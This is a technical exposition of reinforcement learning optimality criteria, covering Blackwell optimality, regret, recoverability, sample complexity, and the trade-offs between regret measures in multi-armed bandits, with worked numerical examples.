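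A small change in policy can also change the average reward abruptly. For example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in a room, and outside is an inescapable trap that gives no reward. If the agent always stays, its average reward is 1. If it leaves with probability 0.001 at each step, it will eventually be trapped, and its average reward is 0. Its discounted value at $\gamma=0.99$ falls only to about 0.91.

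Bias distinguishes between policies with the same average. It is the expected total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its own average:

$$b^\pi=\lim_{m\to\infty}\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m (r_t-g^\pi)\Big].$$

The slow option has bias $-0.36$. A third option that gives a reward of 0.2 now and 0.36 later has the same average but bias $-0.16$. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the average-optimal policies, so it takes the third option. According to *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019), a bias-optimal policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite.

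Comparing both average reward and bias still leaves some ties. A single reward of 1 has average 0 and bias 1 whether it comes now or at the next step, but the earlier reward has a higher discounted value for every discount factor below 1.

Blackwell optimality also breaks these ties. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some discount factor below 1, it is optimal at that factor and every higher one. Of the original two options, the slow one is Blackwell-optimal because it is optimal for every $\gamma$ from 0.9375 up.

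The connection between the three criteria becomes clear if we write out the discounted sums without scaling them to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{quick: }\frac{0.3}{1-\gamma}+0.6,\qquad \text{slow: }\frac{0.36}{1-\gamma}-0.36 .$$

In each sum, the numerator is the average reward and the constant is the bias. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the term with the average dominates, and the bias matters only when comparing policies with equal averages. In general, the sum also has terms that shrink to zero, which break any remaining ties. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Blackwell-optimal policies as maximizing the average first, then the bias, then the later terms in order. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore bias-optimal, and every bias-optimal policy is average-optimal, but neither converse holds.

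### Why finite Markov decision processes have a Blackwell-optimal policy

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. In such a process, it is enough to consider policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and there are finitely many of these. With 3 states and 2 actions, for example, there are 8.

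For such a policy, the discounted sum from each state equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected sum from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving the equations gives each sum as a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two policies' sums is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every $\gamma$ or for only finitely many values of $\gamma$.

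We can now list the discount factors at which two policies tie from some state, leaving out cases where they tie at every discount factor. The list is finite, so it has a largest entry $\bar\gamma$, which is below 1. Between $\bar\gamma$ and 1, the ranking of any two policies from any state stays the same, so a policy that is optimal for one discount factor in this range is optimal for all of them.

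In a known finite process, a single policy can be average-optimal, bias-optimal and optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. A designer who doesn't know exactly which discount factor to use need only choose one close enough to 1.

It can be hard to tell how patient that is, because the best policy may change several times as $\gamma$ rises. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately. Another gives 0, then 6, then $-8$, for a discounted sum of $6\gamma-8\gamma^2$. The delayed rewards are better when $\gamma$ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the immediate reward is better below 1/4 and above 1/2. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 would not change this. With enough states, the better of two policies can switch any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. Raising $\gamma$ until the policy seems to stop changing is therefore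 not a reliable test.

Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a discount factor that is always high enough, using a lower bound on the distance between two roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients. Their formula is very conservative. For the choice between the quick and slow options, it gives a discount factor about $2.5\times10^{-76}$ below 1, although anything above 0.9375 would do. This number can still be written in few enough digits for linear programming to find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

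Blackwell's theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent can wait indefinitely without reward, and if it stops at step $k$, it receives $1-1/k$ at that step and every later one. At step $k$, waiting one more step is better than stopping if $\gamma$ exceeds $1-1/k^2$. The best time to stop is step 10 or 11 at $\gamma=0.99$ and step 100 or 101 at $\gamma=0.9999$. Because this time keeps increasing as $\gamma$ approaches 1, no policy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1. There is no average-optimal policy either, since stopping later always gives a higher average but never stopping gives 0.

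Uncertainty about the transition probabilities can have a similar effect. In a robust Markov decision process, a policy's score is its worst result over a set of possible transition probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the better of two actions changes infinitely often as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. A Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the uncertainty is separate for each state and action and each set of probabilities has finitely many corners.

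### Regret and the two doors

An agent that has to learn its environment cannot simply compute a Blackwell-optimal policy. Regret measures what its ignorance costs, again without discounting. The regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ over $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

The best policy $\pi'$ is chosen with knowledge of the environment, starts from the first step and may depend on $m$. It takes the quick option if $m$ is below 16 and the slow option if $m$ is above 16. An agent that takes the slow option therefore has regret of at most 0.9.

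Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step, $R_m/m$, tends to zero. For example, regret of $\sqrt m$ is sublinear. After a million steps it comes to 1,000, or 0.001 per step. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in it.

The original two-door problem, where the choice is permanent, is not learnable. A policy that picks the left door with probability $p$ has expected regret $(1-p)m$ in environment A and $pm$ in environment B. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more. Choosing at random with $p=1/2$ reduces the worst case from $m$ to $m/2$, and no policy can do better. If the agent can change doors, trying the left door once and then keeping to the better one has regret of at most 1.

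Being able to undo a mistake also matters in Markov decision processes. Leike cites a lower bound on worst-case regret proportional to $\sqrt{SAdm}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $m$ the number of steps. The diameter $d$ is the expected number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the square root is about 28,000, or 2.8% of the maximum possible reward. If one of the states is a trap that the agent can't leave, the diameter is infinite.

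### Recoverability

To guarantee sublinear regret in more general environments, we need a condition that limits the lasting damage from early mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment $\mu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big|\to 0 .$$

Here $\pi^*_\mu$ is the optimal discounted policy for $\mu$. The first expectation is the optimal value at step $t$ for an agent that has followed $\pi^*_\mu$ from the start. The second is the optimal value for an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ until then. In a recoverable environment, an agent that switches to optimal behavior late enough has almost the same expected value from then on as one that always behaved optimally, whatever it did before.

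Bandits are recoverable because past pulls don't affect future rewards. The two-door problem isn't, since the difference is 1 at every step after the first.

Whether other environments are recoverable depends on the discounting. Suppose that after a mistake the agent needs 10 steps without reward to get back to where it can earn 1 per step. At $\gamma=0.9$ its optimal value after a mistake is $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, instead of 1. This loss is the same at step 1,000,000 as at step 10, so the environment isn't recoverable. With weights $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$, the next ten steps carry about 5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000, so the loss tends to zero and the environment is recoverable.

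Leike and colleagues state more generally that if the effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent cannot observe the state. Weakly communicating means, roughly, that the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. They call recoverability a very strong assumption under geometric discounting, because the environment would have to allow faster recovery as time goes on.

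### From long-run optimality to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues prove that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discounting meets three conditions. Every step must have positive weight, the weights must never increase, and the ratio of the effective horizon to the agent's age must approach zero.

The proof compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with the best policy for $m$ steps, $\pi_m$. At a late step $t$, the expected values satisfy

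$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}[V^{\pi_m}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}[V^*]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^{\pi}] .$$

The inequality holds because no policy exceeds the optimal value. The first approximation follows from recoverability, which makes the optimal value nearly the same whichever of the two policies was followed so far. The second follows from asymptotic optimality in mean. From some step $t_0$ onwards, the discounted value of $\pi_m$ therefore exceeds that of $\pi$ by less than $\varepsilon$, and the same $t_0$ works for every $m$.

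This bounds discounted sums, while regret is a plain sum. Let $d_k$ be the difference between the two policies' expected rewards at step $k$, so that regret is the sum of the $d_k$ up to step $m$. We can rebuild the plain sum by adding up the discounted advantages measured from each step between $t_0$ and $m$. At $\gamma=0.9$, for example, we count the advantage measured from step $t_0$ ten times and each later one once, and every $d_k$ from $t_0$ to $m$ then has total weight exactly 1. The only error comes from rewards after step $m$, which enter the last few discounted sums. The result is

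$$R_m(\pi,\mu)\;\le\;t_0+(m+1-t_0)\,\varepsilon+H_m(\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after $m$ that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Take a bandit with $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $t_0=10{,}000$. After a million steps the three terms are 10,000, about 9,900 and about 470, so regret is at most about 2% of the number of steps. Dividing by $m$ and letting $m$ grow leaves only $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like.

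Each condition on the discounting has a purpose. An agent that gives some steps no weight has no reason to avoid losses on those steps, and weights that rise and fall have a similar effect. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, a single exploration phase can take up a constant fraction of the agent's life, so the agent can lose a constant fraction of the total reward by exploring.

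Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class if the discounting meets these conditions. The theorem doesn't give a rate, because $t_0$ depends on how quickly the agent learns, and nothing is known about that in general.

The converse is false. The policy that pulls a worthless arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, but its regret after a million steps is only 20.

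### When the optimal policy itself has linear regret

An agent can have linear regret even if it knows the environment and follows the optimal discounted policy. At $\gamma=0.9$, this policy takes the quick option. Its regret after $m$ steps is $0.06m-0.96$ once $m$ exceeds 16, or about 59 after 1,000 steps.

The loss can be far larger. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and nothing afterwards, while the other gives nothing for ten steps and 1 per step afterwards. At $\gamma=0.9$ the first has value 0.65 and the second 0.35. The optimal discounted policy takes the first, and its regret after $m$ steps is $m-20$, which is nearly all the reward available when $m$ is large.

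Neither environment is recoverable. This time, departing from the optimal policy improves the agent's later prospects, which is why the definition uses the absolute difference. In a recoverable environment, the theorem also applies to the optimal discounted policy, so that policy's regret is sublinear.

A growing horizon doesn't prevent this kind of loss if the irrevocable choice comes early. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the weight falls on the first step, so the quick option is worth 0.6 and the slow one 0.18. By the time the agent is patient enough to prefer the slow option, that option is no longer available.

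### Adding a deadline

Both sublinear regret and asymptotic optimality allow learning to take any finite amount of time. The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion sets a limit. In the version that *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, a learner experiments in a Markov decision process and then outputs a policy $\hat\pi$. In every process in the class, this policy must satisfy

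$$P\big(V^{\hat\pi}\ge V^*-\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The policy is approximately correct, to within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The paper's goal is to find algorithms whose sample requirements are polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Another version suits an agent that never stops learning. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, count the steps at which the agent's gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. The agent's sample complexity is at most $\Lambda$ if, in every environment in the class, this count exceeds $\Lambda$ with probability less than $\delta$. This limits the number of these steps, but they can occur at any time.

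Counting bad steps can lead to very different judgments from adding up lost rewards. The following table uses $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.05:

| Agent | Regret after 1,000,000 steps | Steps with a gap above 0.05 | Gap tends to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the wrong door, irrevocably | 1,000,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Pulls an arm that pays 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise one that pays 1 | 20 | Infinitely many | No |
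| Always pulls an arm that pays 0.97 when another pays 1 | 30,000 | 0 | No |

The agent behind the wrong door makes only one bad step because no agent could do better from there. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that, in some contrived classes, an agent should jump straight into a trap to minimize its sample complexity. They regard this as a failure of the criterion.

### Where deadlines exist

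Lattimore and colleagues prove a limit for any finite class of $N$ environments, without assumptions about traps or repeated states. Their agent, MERL, keeps a list of plausible environments and looks for the policy whose value differs most between two of them. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward it receives with the two predicted values. At least one prediction must be substantially wrong, and MERL removes an environment once its accumulated errors are too large to be due to chance. If no policy's value differs much between the remaining environments, MERL follows a policy that is optimal for the first environment on the list and must therefore be nearly optimal for the true one.

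With value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of bad steps is at most

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon}.$$

The constants are so large that the full formula gives about $2\times10^{14}$ steps for 100 environments with $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Sunehag and Hutter's bound for an optimistic agent in 100 deterministic environments is about 2,300 steps at the same tolerance.

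The dependence on $N$ is unavoidable in general. If each of $N$ environments has a different best action, and trying one action reveals nothing about the others, the agent may have to try them all. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar result for learners that output a policy. Without further assumptions, the number of samples can grow with the number of possible action sequences, which is over a billion for 2 actions and 30 steps.

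Structure can make learning much faster. In a Markov decision process, what the agent learns about one state rules out many environments at once, so the sample complexity grows at most quadratically with the number of states. Some infinite classes also have finite sample-complexity bounds. If finitely many representative environments can approximate the value of every policy, after every history and in every environment in the class, a variant of MERL has a bound that uses the number of representatives in place of $N$.

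The class of all computable environments has no common deadline, even if we consider only harmless prediction tasks. Suppose the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence, receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and then sees the bit. For every $n$, the class contains all $2^n$ sequences that begin with any $n$ bits and continue with zeros. Any policy gets half of the first $n$ guesses wrong on average across these sequences, so it makes at least $n/2$ mistakes in expectation on at least one of them. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed limit on the number of bad steps holds for the whole class.

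An agent can still learn each of these sequences eventually, as Solomonoff's predictor does. But the limit on that predictor's errors depends on the sequence's complexity, so an agent that doesn't know how complex its environment is can't use such a limit to tell when it has finished learning.

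## Bandit problems: where the trade-offs between criteria can be measured

No deadline for learning holds for all computable environments, so it is often impossible to calculate how much an agent must give up on one criterion to do better on another. Bandit problems are simple enough to allow this calculation. The agent chooses repeatedly among $K$ arms with unknown average rewards. Since pulling an arm doesn't affect later rewards, the agent loses reward only because it doesn't know which arm is best.

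### Three kinds of regret

Let $\mu_i$ be the average reward of arm $i$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these averages, and $N_i(m)$ the number of times the agent pulls arm $i$ in $m$ steps. The agent's regret is

$$R_m=\sum_{i}(\mu^*-\mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(m)].$$

Problem-specific regret is the regret for one fixed set of average rewards. Worst-case regret is the largest regret, for a given $m$, over all the sets the agent might face. Prior-averaged regret, also called Bayesian regret, is the average regret under a prior. An agent that minimizes Bayesian regret is Bayes-optimal for total reward over $m$ steps, because its choices don't affect the informed policy's reward. If the agent maximizes discounted reward instead, incomplete learning can leave it on an inferior arm, and its regret then grows linearly.

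A well-informed prior can make regret very small. Suppose an agent is certain that one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but considers each arm equally likely to be the better one. It always pulls the arm that is more likely to be better, given what it has seen. After $t$ pulls, the probability that it chooses the wrong arm next is at most about $0.995^t$. These probabilities sum to less than 198 over all $t$, and each wrong pull lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so the agent's regret stays below 20 however long it continues.

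But if the success rates are actually 0.6 and 0.8, this agent may settle on the arm with rate 0.6, because that arm performs as well as the agent expects the better arm to. It then loses 0.2 per step forever.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

An agent that has to cope with every combination of success rates cannot keep its regret bounded. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985 for consistent agents, meaning agents whose regret in every problem of the class eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of $m$. This condition excludes an agent that always pulls the left arm, which has no regret when that arm is best and linear regret otherwise. As Ménard and Garivier (2017), in *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits*, state the result, a consistent agent must pull each inferior arm $i$ at least

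$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(m)]\;\ge\;\frac{\ln m}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}\,(1-o(1))$$

times. Here $o(1)$ stands for a term that tends to zero as $m$ grows, and $\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of an arm with average $\mu_i$ and those of an arm with average $\mu^*$. The divergence is small when the two are hard to tell apart.

For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is

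$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.0204.$$

Over 10,000 steps, $\ln m$ is about 9.21, so the formula requires about 451 pulls of the worse arm. Each pull adds 0.1 to the regret, so the leading term is about 45. After a million steps, the leading term is about 68.

The proof compares the actual problem with a second one in which the worse arm's rate is slightly above 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the agent pulls this arm $n$ times in the second problem, the probability that the results look typical of a rate of 0.5 is about $e^{-0.0204n}$. An agent that made only half the required pulls would therefore be misled with probability about $m^{-1/2}$. It would then neglect the best arm for nearly all $m$ steps, so its expected regret in the second problem would grow roughly as $\sqrt m$, which consistency rules out.

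### The worst-case bound

The lower bound on worst-case regret has a different form. For any number of steps $m\ge K$, every agent has regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{Km}$ in some problem. With two arms and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 141 times the constant.

The hardest problems are those where the best arm is better by about $\sqrt{K/m}$, here 0.014. Telling two such arms apart takes on the order of $m/K$ pulls of each, so doing this for all $K$ arms would take roughly all $m$ of the agent's pulls. Other problems are easier because the agent can detect a larger difference sooner, and loses less reward per mistake when the difference is smaller.

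The figures of 45 and 141 therefore answer different questions. The Lai–Robbins figure describes how regret grows in one fixed problem once $m$ is large, while the worst-case figure fixes $m$ and then looks for the hardest problem. The following table applies the Lai–Robbins formula to several problems with $m=10{,}000$:

| Success rates | Required pulls of the worse arm | Leading term of regret | Regret from always pulling the worse arm |
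|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 41 | 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 451 | 45 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.52 | 11,504 | 230 | 200 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 46,042 | 460 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the formula requires more pulls than the 10,000 steps available, so it applies only to longer runs. The worst-case bound covers these cases, where the arms have similar average rewards.

### Meeting both bounds

An agent could meet one bound and still do badly on the other. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms calculate the highest plausible average reward for each arm, given its results so far, and pull the arm with the highest value. According to *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015), the standard version has regret of the right order in each fixed problem, but its worst-case regret is too high by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln m}$. An algorithm called MOSS removes this factor, but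 in some fixed problems it has much higher regret than UCB. The effect is hard to observe, since Lattimore's example needed a billion steps and 1,000 arms.

Ménard and Garivier showed that one algorithm can meet both criteria. They started from KL-UCB, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to decide what is plausible. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, had proved that it reaches the Lai–Robbins bound when every reward is 0 or 1. The new version, kl-UCB++, gives an arm with observed average $\hat\mu$ after $n$ pulls the score

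$$U=\max\Big\{u:\ \mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu,u)\le\frac{g(n)}{n}\Big\},\qquad g(n)=\ln_+\!\Big(\frac{m}{Kn}\Big(1+\ln_+^2\frac{m}{Kn}\Big)\Big),$$

where $\ln_+$ is the logarithm, or zero if the logarithm is negative.

With two arms and 10,000 steps, an arm that has produced a reward half the time scores 0.68 after 100 pulls and 0.54 after 1,000. After 5,000 pulls, or $m/K$, it scores 0.5 and no longer gets a bonus for uncertainty. Losing the bonus makes almost no difference in easy problems, because the agent abandons inferior arms much earlier. When the arms' average rewards are very close, it prevents the agent from spending too long on an inferior arm.

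The algorithm matches the Lai–Robbins bound, including the constant. Its worst-case regret is at most $76\sqrt{VKm}$ plus a term proportional to $K$, where $V$ is the largest variance a reward can have. The algorithm is therefore minimax optimal only up to a constant factor. For rewards of 0 or 1, $V$ is 1/4, and the worst-case bound for two arms over 10,000 steps is about 5,400, far more than the agent could lose in any row of the table. This bound falls below 1% of the number of steps only after about 29 million steps.

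The algorithm needs to know $m$ in advance, and it matches the Lai–Robbins bound exactly only for certain families of reward distributions, including normal rewards with known variance. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) presents another algorithm with optimal bounds of both kinds.

The two criteria therefore do not conflict over how fast regret grows, but other pairs do. Adding a requirement sometimes multiplies regret by a constant, and sometimes forces it to grow at a faster rate, such as $\sqrt m$ instead of $\ln m$. With a faster rate, the proportional increase in regret keeps growing the longer the agent runs.

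### Rare but very large losses

Two agents can have the same expected regret although one loses a little every time and the other occasionally loses almost everything. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that every algorithm that matches the Lai–Robbins bound exactly takes the second kind of risk. For normally distributed rewards and many other continuous distributions, the number of pulls of the second-best arm satisfies

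$$\frac{\ln P(N_2(m)>x)}{\ln x}\to -1,$$

uniformly for $x$ between $m^{a}$ and $(1-a)m$, for any $a$ between 0 and 1. The probability of more than $x$ wrong pulls thus falls roughly as $1/x$. It cannot fall much more slowly, because the expected number of wrong pulls would then grow faster than $\ln m$.

The cause is an unlucky start. Suppose the best arm has average $\mu_1$, but its early results look like those of an arm with average $z$, below the second-best arm's average $\mu_2$. An optimized algorithm tests such an arm only about $\ln m/\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_2)$ times in $m$ steps. The probability that the bad luck lasts through all these tests is about

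$$\exp\Big(-\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_1)\,\frac{\ln m}{\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_2)}\Big)=m^{-\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_1)/\mathrm{kl}(z,\mu_2)}.$$

For normal rewards, the exponent approaches $-1$ as $z$ becomes very low.

If rewards are 0 or 1, the worst possible start is an unbroken run of failures, and the probability of large regret falls somewhat faster than $1/x$. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the exponent is $-\ln 0.4/\ln 0.5$, or about $-1.32$. Over 10,000 steps, the algorithm tests an arm that has never succeeded only about 13 times. The better arm fails 13 times in a row with probability about 7 in a million, and the agent may then lose nearly 1,000 units of reward. For rates of 0.51 and 0.5, the exponent is $-1.03$, so when the success rates are close, the probability falls at almost the $1/x$ rate.

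Such events are rare, but they dominate any measure that penalizes large losses heavily. When the exponent is $-1$, the expected square of the number of wrong pulls grows almost as fast as $m$, although the expected number grows only as $\ln m$.

They also make the algorithm sensitive to wrong assumptions. If the designer assumes normal rewards with half their true variance, the exponent for KL-UCB becomes $-1/2$, and expected regret grows roughly as $\sqrt m$ or faster. Even if the designer has the variance right, expected regret grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$ or faster when each reward from an arm has a correlation of 0.5 with that arm's previous reward.

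More exploration reduces the risk. Fan and Glynn divide the divergence in KL-UCB by $1+b$, with $b>0$, so the algorithm needs more evidence before it neglects an arm. This makes the exponent $-(1+b)$ or lower in every problem of the class. They also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee must pull each inferior arm at least $1+b$ times as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires. With $b=1$, the leading term for rates of 0.5 and 0.6 over 10,000 steps rises from 45 to 90. This choice of $b$ also keeps regret logarithmic for normal rewards if the true variance is up to twice what the designer assumed.

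This conflict affects only constant factors. The agent incurs twice as much regret from exploration, but its regret still grows as $\ln m$. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) studies the same subject for more general rewards.

### Making large losses exponentially unlikely

A designer might want the probability of a large loss to fall exponentially in some power of $m$, instead of as a fixed power such as $m^{-2}$. This is incompatible with logarithmic regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, prove the reason for two arms with normal noise. Take a problem in which arm 2 is best, and a second problem that differs only in that arm 2's average is now below arm 1's. If the agent's average regret per step tends to zero in every problem, then for large $m$

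$$P_{\text{first}}(\text{regret}>x)\;\ge\;\exp\big(-C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{second}}[\text{regret}]\big)$$

for some constant $C$, even when $x$ is a fixed fraction of the largest possible regret in the first problem.

An agent with low regret in the second problem rarely pulls arm 2 there. If arm 2's early rewards are low in the first problem, the agent rarely pulls it there either, and collects too little data to discover the mistake. If regret in the second problem is proportional to $\ln m$, the right side is only a negative power of $m$. For the right side to be exponentially small, regret in the second problem must grow as a power of $m$.

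Simchi-Levi and colleagues derive the full trade-off, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If an agent knows the number of steps $m$ in advance and has regret of order $m^\beta$ in each fixed problem, the lowest achievable probability of a large regret is about $\exp(-m^\beta)$. For $\beta=1/2$ and $m=10{,}000$, this is $e^{-100}$. With this choice of $\beta$, the agent's regret is of order $\sqrt m$ even in easy problems. After a million steps, $\sqrt m$ is 1,000, while the Lai–Robbins leading term is 68 for rates of 0.5 and 0.6.

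The paper achieves this with successive elimination, which pulls the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Wider intervals than usual make the agent very unlikely to drop the best arm, but it also keeps pulling inferior arms for longer. An agent that doesn't know $m$ has less protection against moderate losses, since its probability of regret above $x$ is about $\exp(-x^\beta)$ at best. For $\beta=1/2$, a million steps and a loss of 10,000, this is $e^{-100}$, compared with $e^{-1000}$ for an agent that knows $m$.

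An agent can make large losses exponentially unlikely and still achieve the best rate of worst-case regret, because worst-case regret must grow as $\sqrt m$ anyway. It gives up only the best rate of problem-specific regret. A designer who fears large losses more than small losses in easy problems may therefore prefer an agent that is minimax optimal but not asymptotically optimal.

### Learning cheaply or recommending well

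Sometimes the purpose of a trial is to choose one option for later use. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease with tests of a cosmetic cream. A patient who gets the wrong treatment suffers during the trial, so regret matters at every step. With the cream, the quality of the product that goes on sale matters instead. They measure this by simple regret, the difference between the average reward of the best arm and that of the arm the agent recommends after $m$ steps.

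Low regret during the trial limits how reliable the recommendation can be. Suppose an agent's regret is at most a constant times some function $\varepsilon(m)$ in every problem with rewards of 0 or 1. Take any three or more success rates that are all different and below 1. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for some assignment of these rates to the arms,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}]\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(m)},$$

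where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two highest rates and $D$ is a constant that depends on the rates. They have to allow a reassignment because an agent that always recommends the left arm is right whenever that arm happens to be best.

The proof considers the event that the best and the worst arm both fail on every pull. A low-regret agent pulls arms that keep failing only on the order of $\varepsilon(m)$ times, so the probability of this event is at least exponential in $-\varepsilon(m)$. When it happens, the agent has no evidence to tell the two arms apart, so whatever it recommends, it misses the best arm at least half the time on average over the two ways of assigning their success rates.

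If regret is logarithmic, simple regret can fall no faster than a power of $m$. Pulling all the arms equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially, but makes regret during the trial grow linearly. With rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and 30,000 steps, equal sampling loses 3,000 units of reward, while the Lai–Robbins leading term is about 76. The bound on simple regret is about $4\times10^{-45}$ after equal sampling, and about $3\times10^{-8}$ for a UCB algorithm with moderate exploration that recommends its most-pulled arm.

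Both numbers are negligible, so few designers would accept a trade-off to get the improvement in this example. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorem as a result about large $m$ and report that UCB can give better recommendations than equal sampling after a small or moderate number of steps. Neither method is necessarily the best for recommendations. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a strategy called Successive Rejects, which works in $K-1$ phases and is optimal for this purpose up to a logarithmic factor.

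The conflict almost disappears if we consider the worst-case problem for each number of steps $m$. No strategy can then guarantee simple regret below a constant times $\sqrt{K/m}$, and both equal sampling and UCB come within a logarithmic factor of this bound. When the best arms are too close to tell apart in $m$ steps, extra exploration cannot make the recommendation reliable.

*Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) studies the trade-offs between these two goals over a fixed number of steps and gives an algorithm that nearly achieves the best ones. It also proves that no algorithm is optimal for both goals if an adversary chooses the rewards.

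### Favoring one option

A company that tries out new strategies may want a specially low regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. Lattimore calculated what this costs. Let $B_i$ be the agent's worst-case regret relative to always pulling arm $i$. The achievable combinations are, up to constant factors, those that satisfy

$$B_i\;\ge\;\min\Big\{m,\ \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{m}{B_j}\Big\}\qquad\text{for every arm } i.$$

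The lower bound assumes normally distributed noise and holds only up to a factor of 8. The algorithm that achieves these combinations may have 252 times the stated regret.

For two arms, the condition is that $B_1B_2$ is at least $m$. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that treats the arms equally can have a guarantee of 100 for each. Reducing the guarantee for one arm to 10 raises the other to 1,000. With ten arms, equal treatment gives 300 each, but if the guarantee for one arm is 50, the guarantee for at least one other arm must be 1,800 or more.

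Suppose we allow the agent a regret of at most $B_1$ when arm 1 is best. If arm 2 is worse by $\epsilon$, the agent can pull it at most $B_1/\epsilon$ times. Telling whether arm 2 is worse or better by $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ pulls. When $\epsilon$ is smaller than about $1/B_1$, this is more pulls than the limit allows. The agent then has to keep pulling arm 1 even if arm 2 is better, and loses about $m\epsilon$ over $m$ rounds. For $\epsilon=1/B_1$, the loss is about $m/B_1$.

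The cost is due to the agent seeing only the rewards of the arm it pulls. If it saw the rewards of both arms at every step, it could give arm $i$ a prior weight $\rho_i$ and guarantee regret of order $\sqrt{m\ln(1/\rho_i)}$. The following table compares the two situations for 10,000 steps, without constant factors:

| Guarantee for the favored arm | Guarantee for the other arm, seeing only the chosen arm's reward | Guarantee for the other arm, seeing both rewards |
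|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 123 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 215 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 303 |

If the guarantee for the favored arm stays constant as $m$ grows, the guarantee for every other arm must grow linearly in $m$.

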